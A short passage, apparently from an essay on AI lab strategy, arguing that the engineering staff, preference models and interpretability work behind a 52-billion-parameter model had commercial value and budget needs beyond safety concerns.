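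Any company training a model with 52 billion parameters would have needed people like Brown, Henighan and Jones, whether or not it cared about safety. Jones argued for hiring engineers largely because the software was so large, and OpenAI had needed the same skills for GPT-3. Even preference models have an obvious commercial use, because customers also want better answers. The interpretability research depended much less on a large budget. A university group could probably have trained the small models in the second paper, but it would have had trouble checking the ideas on large models, which Elhage and colleagues were able to do.
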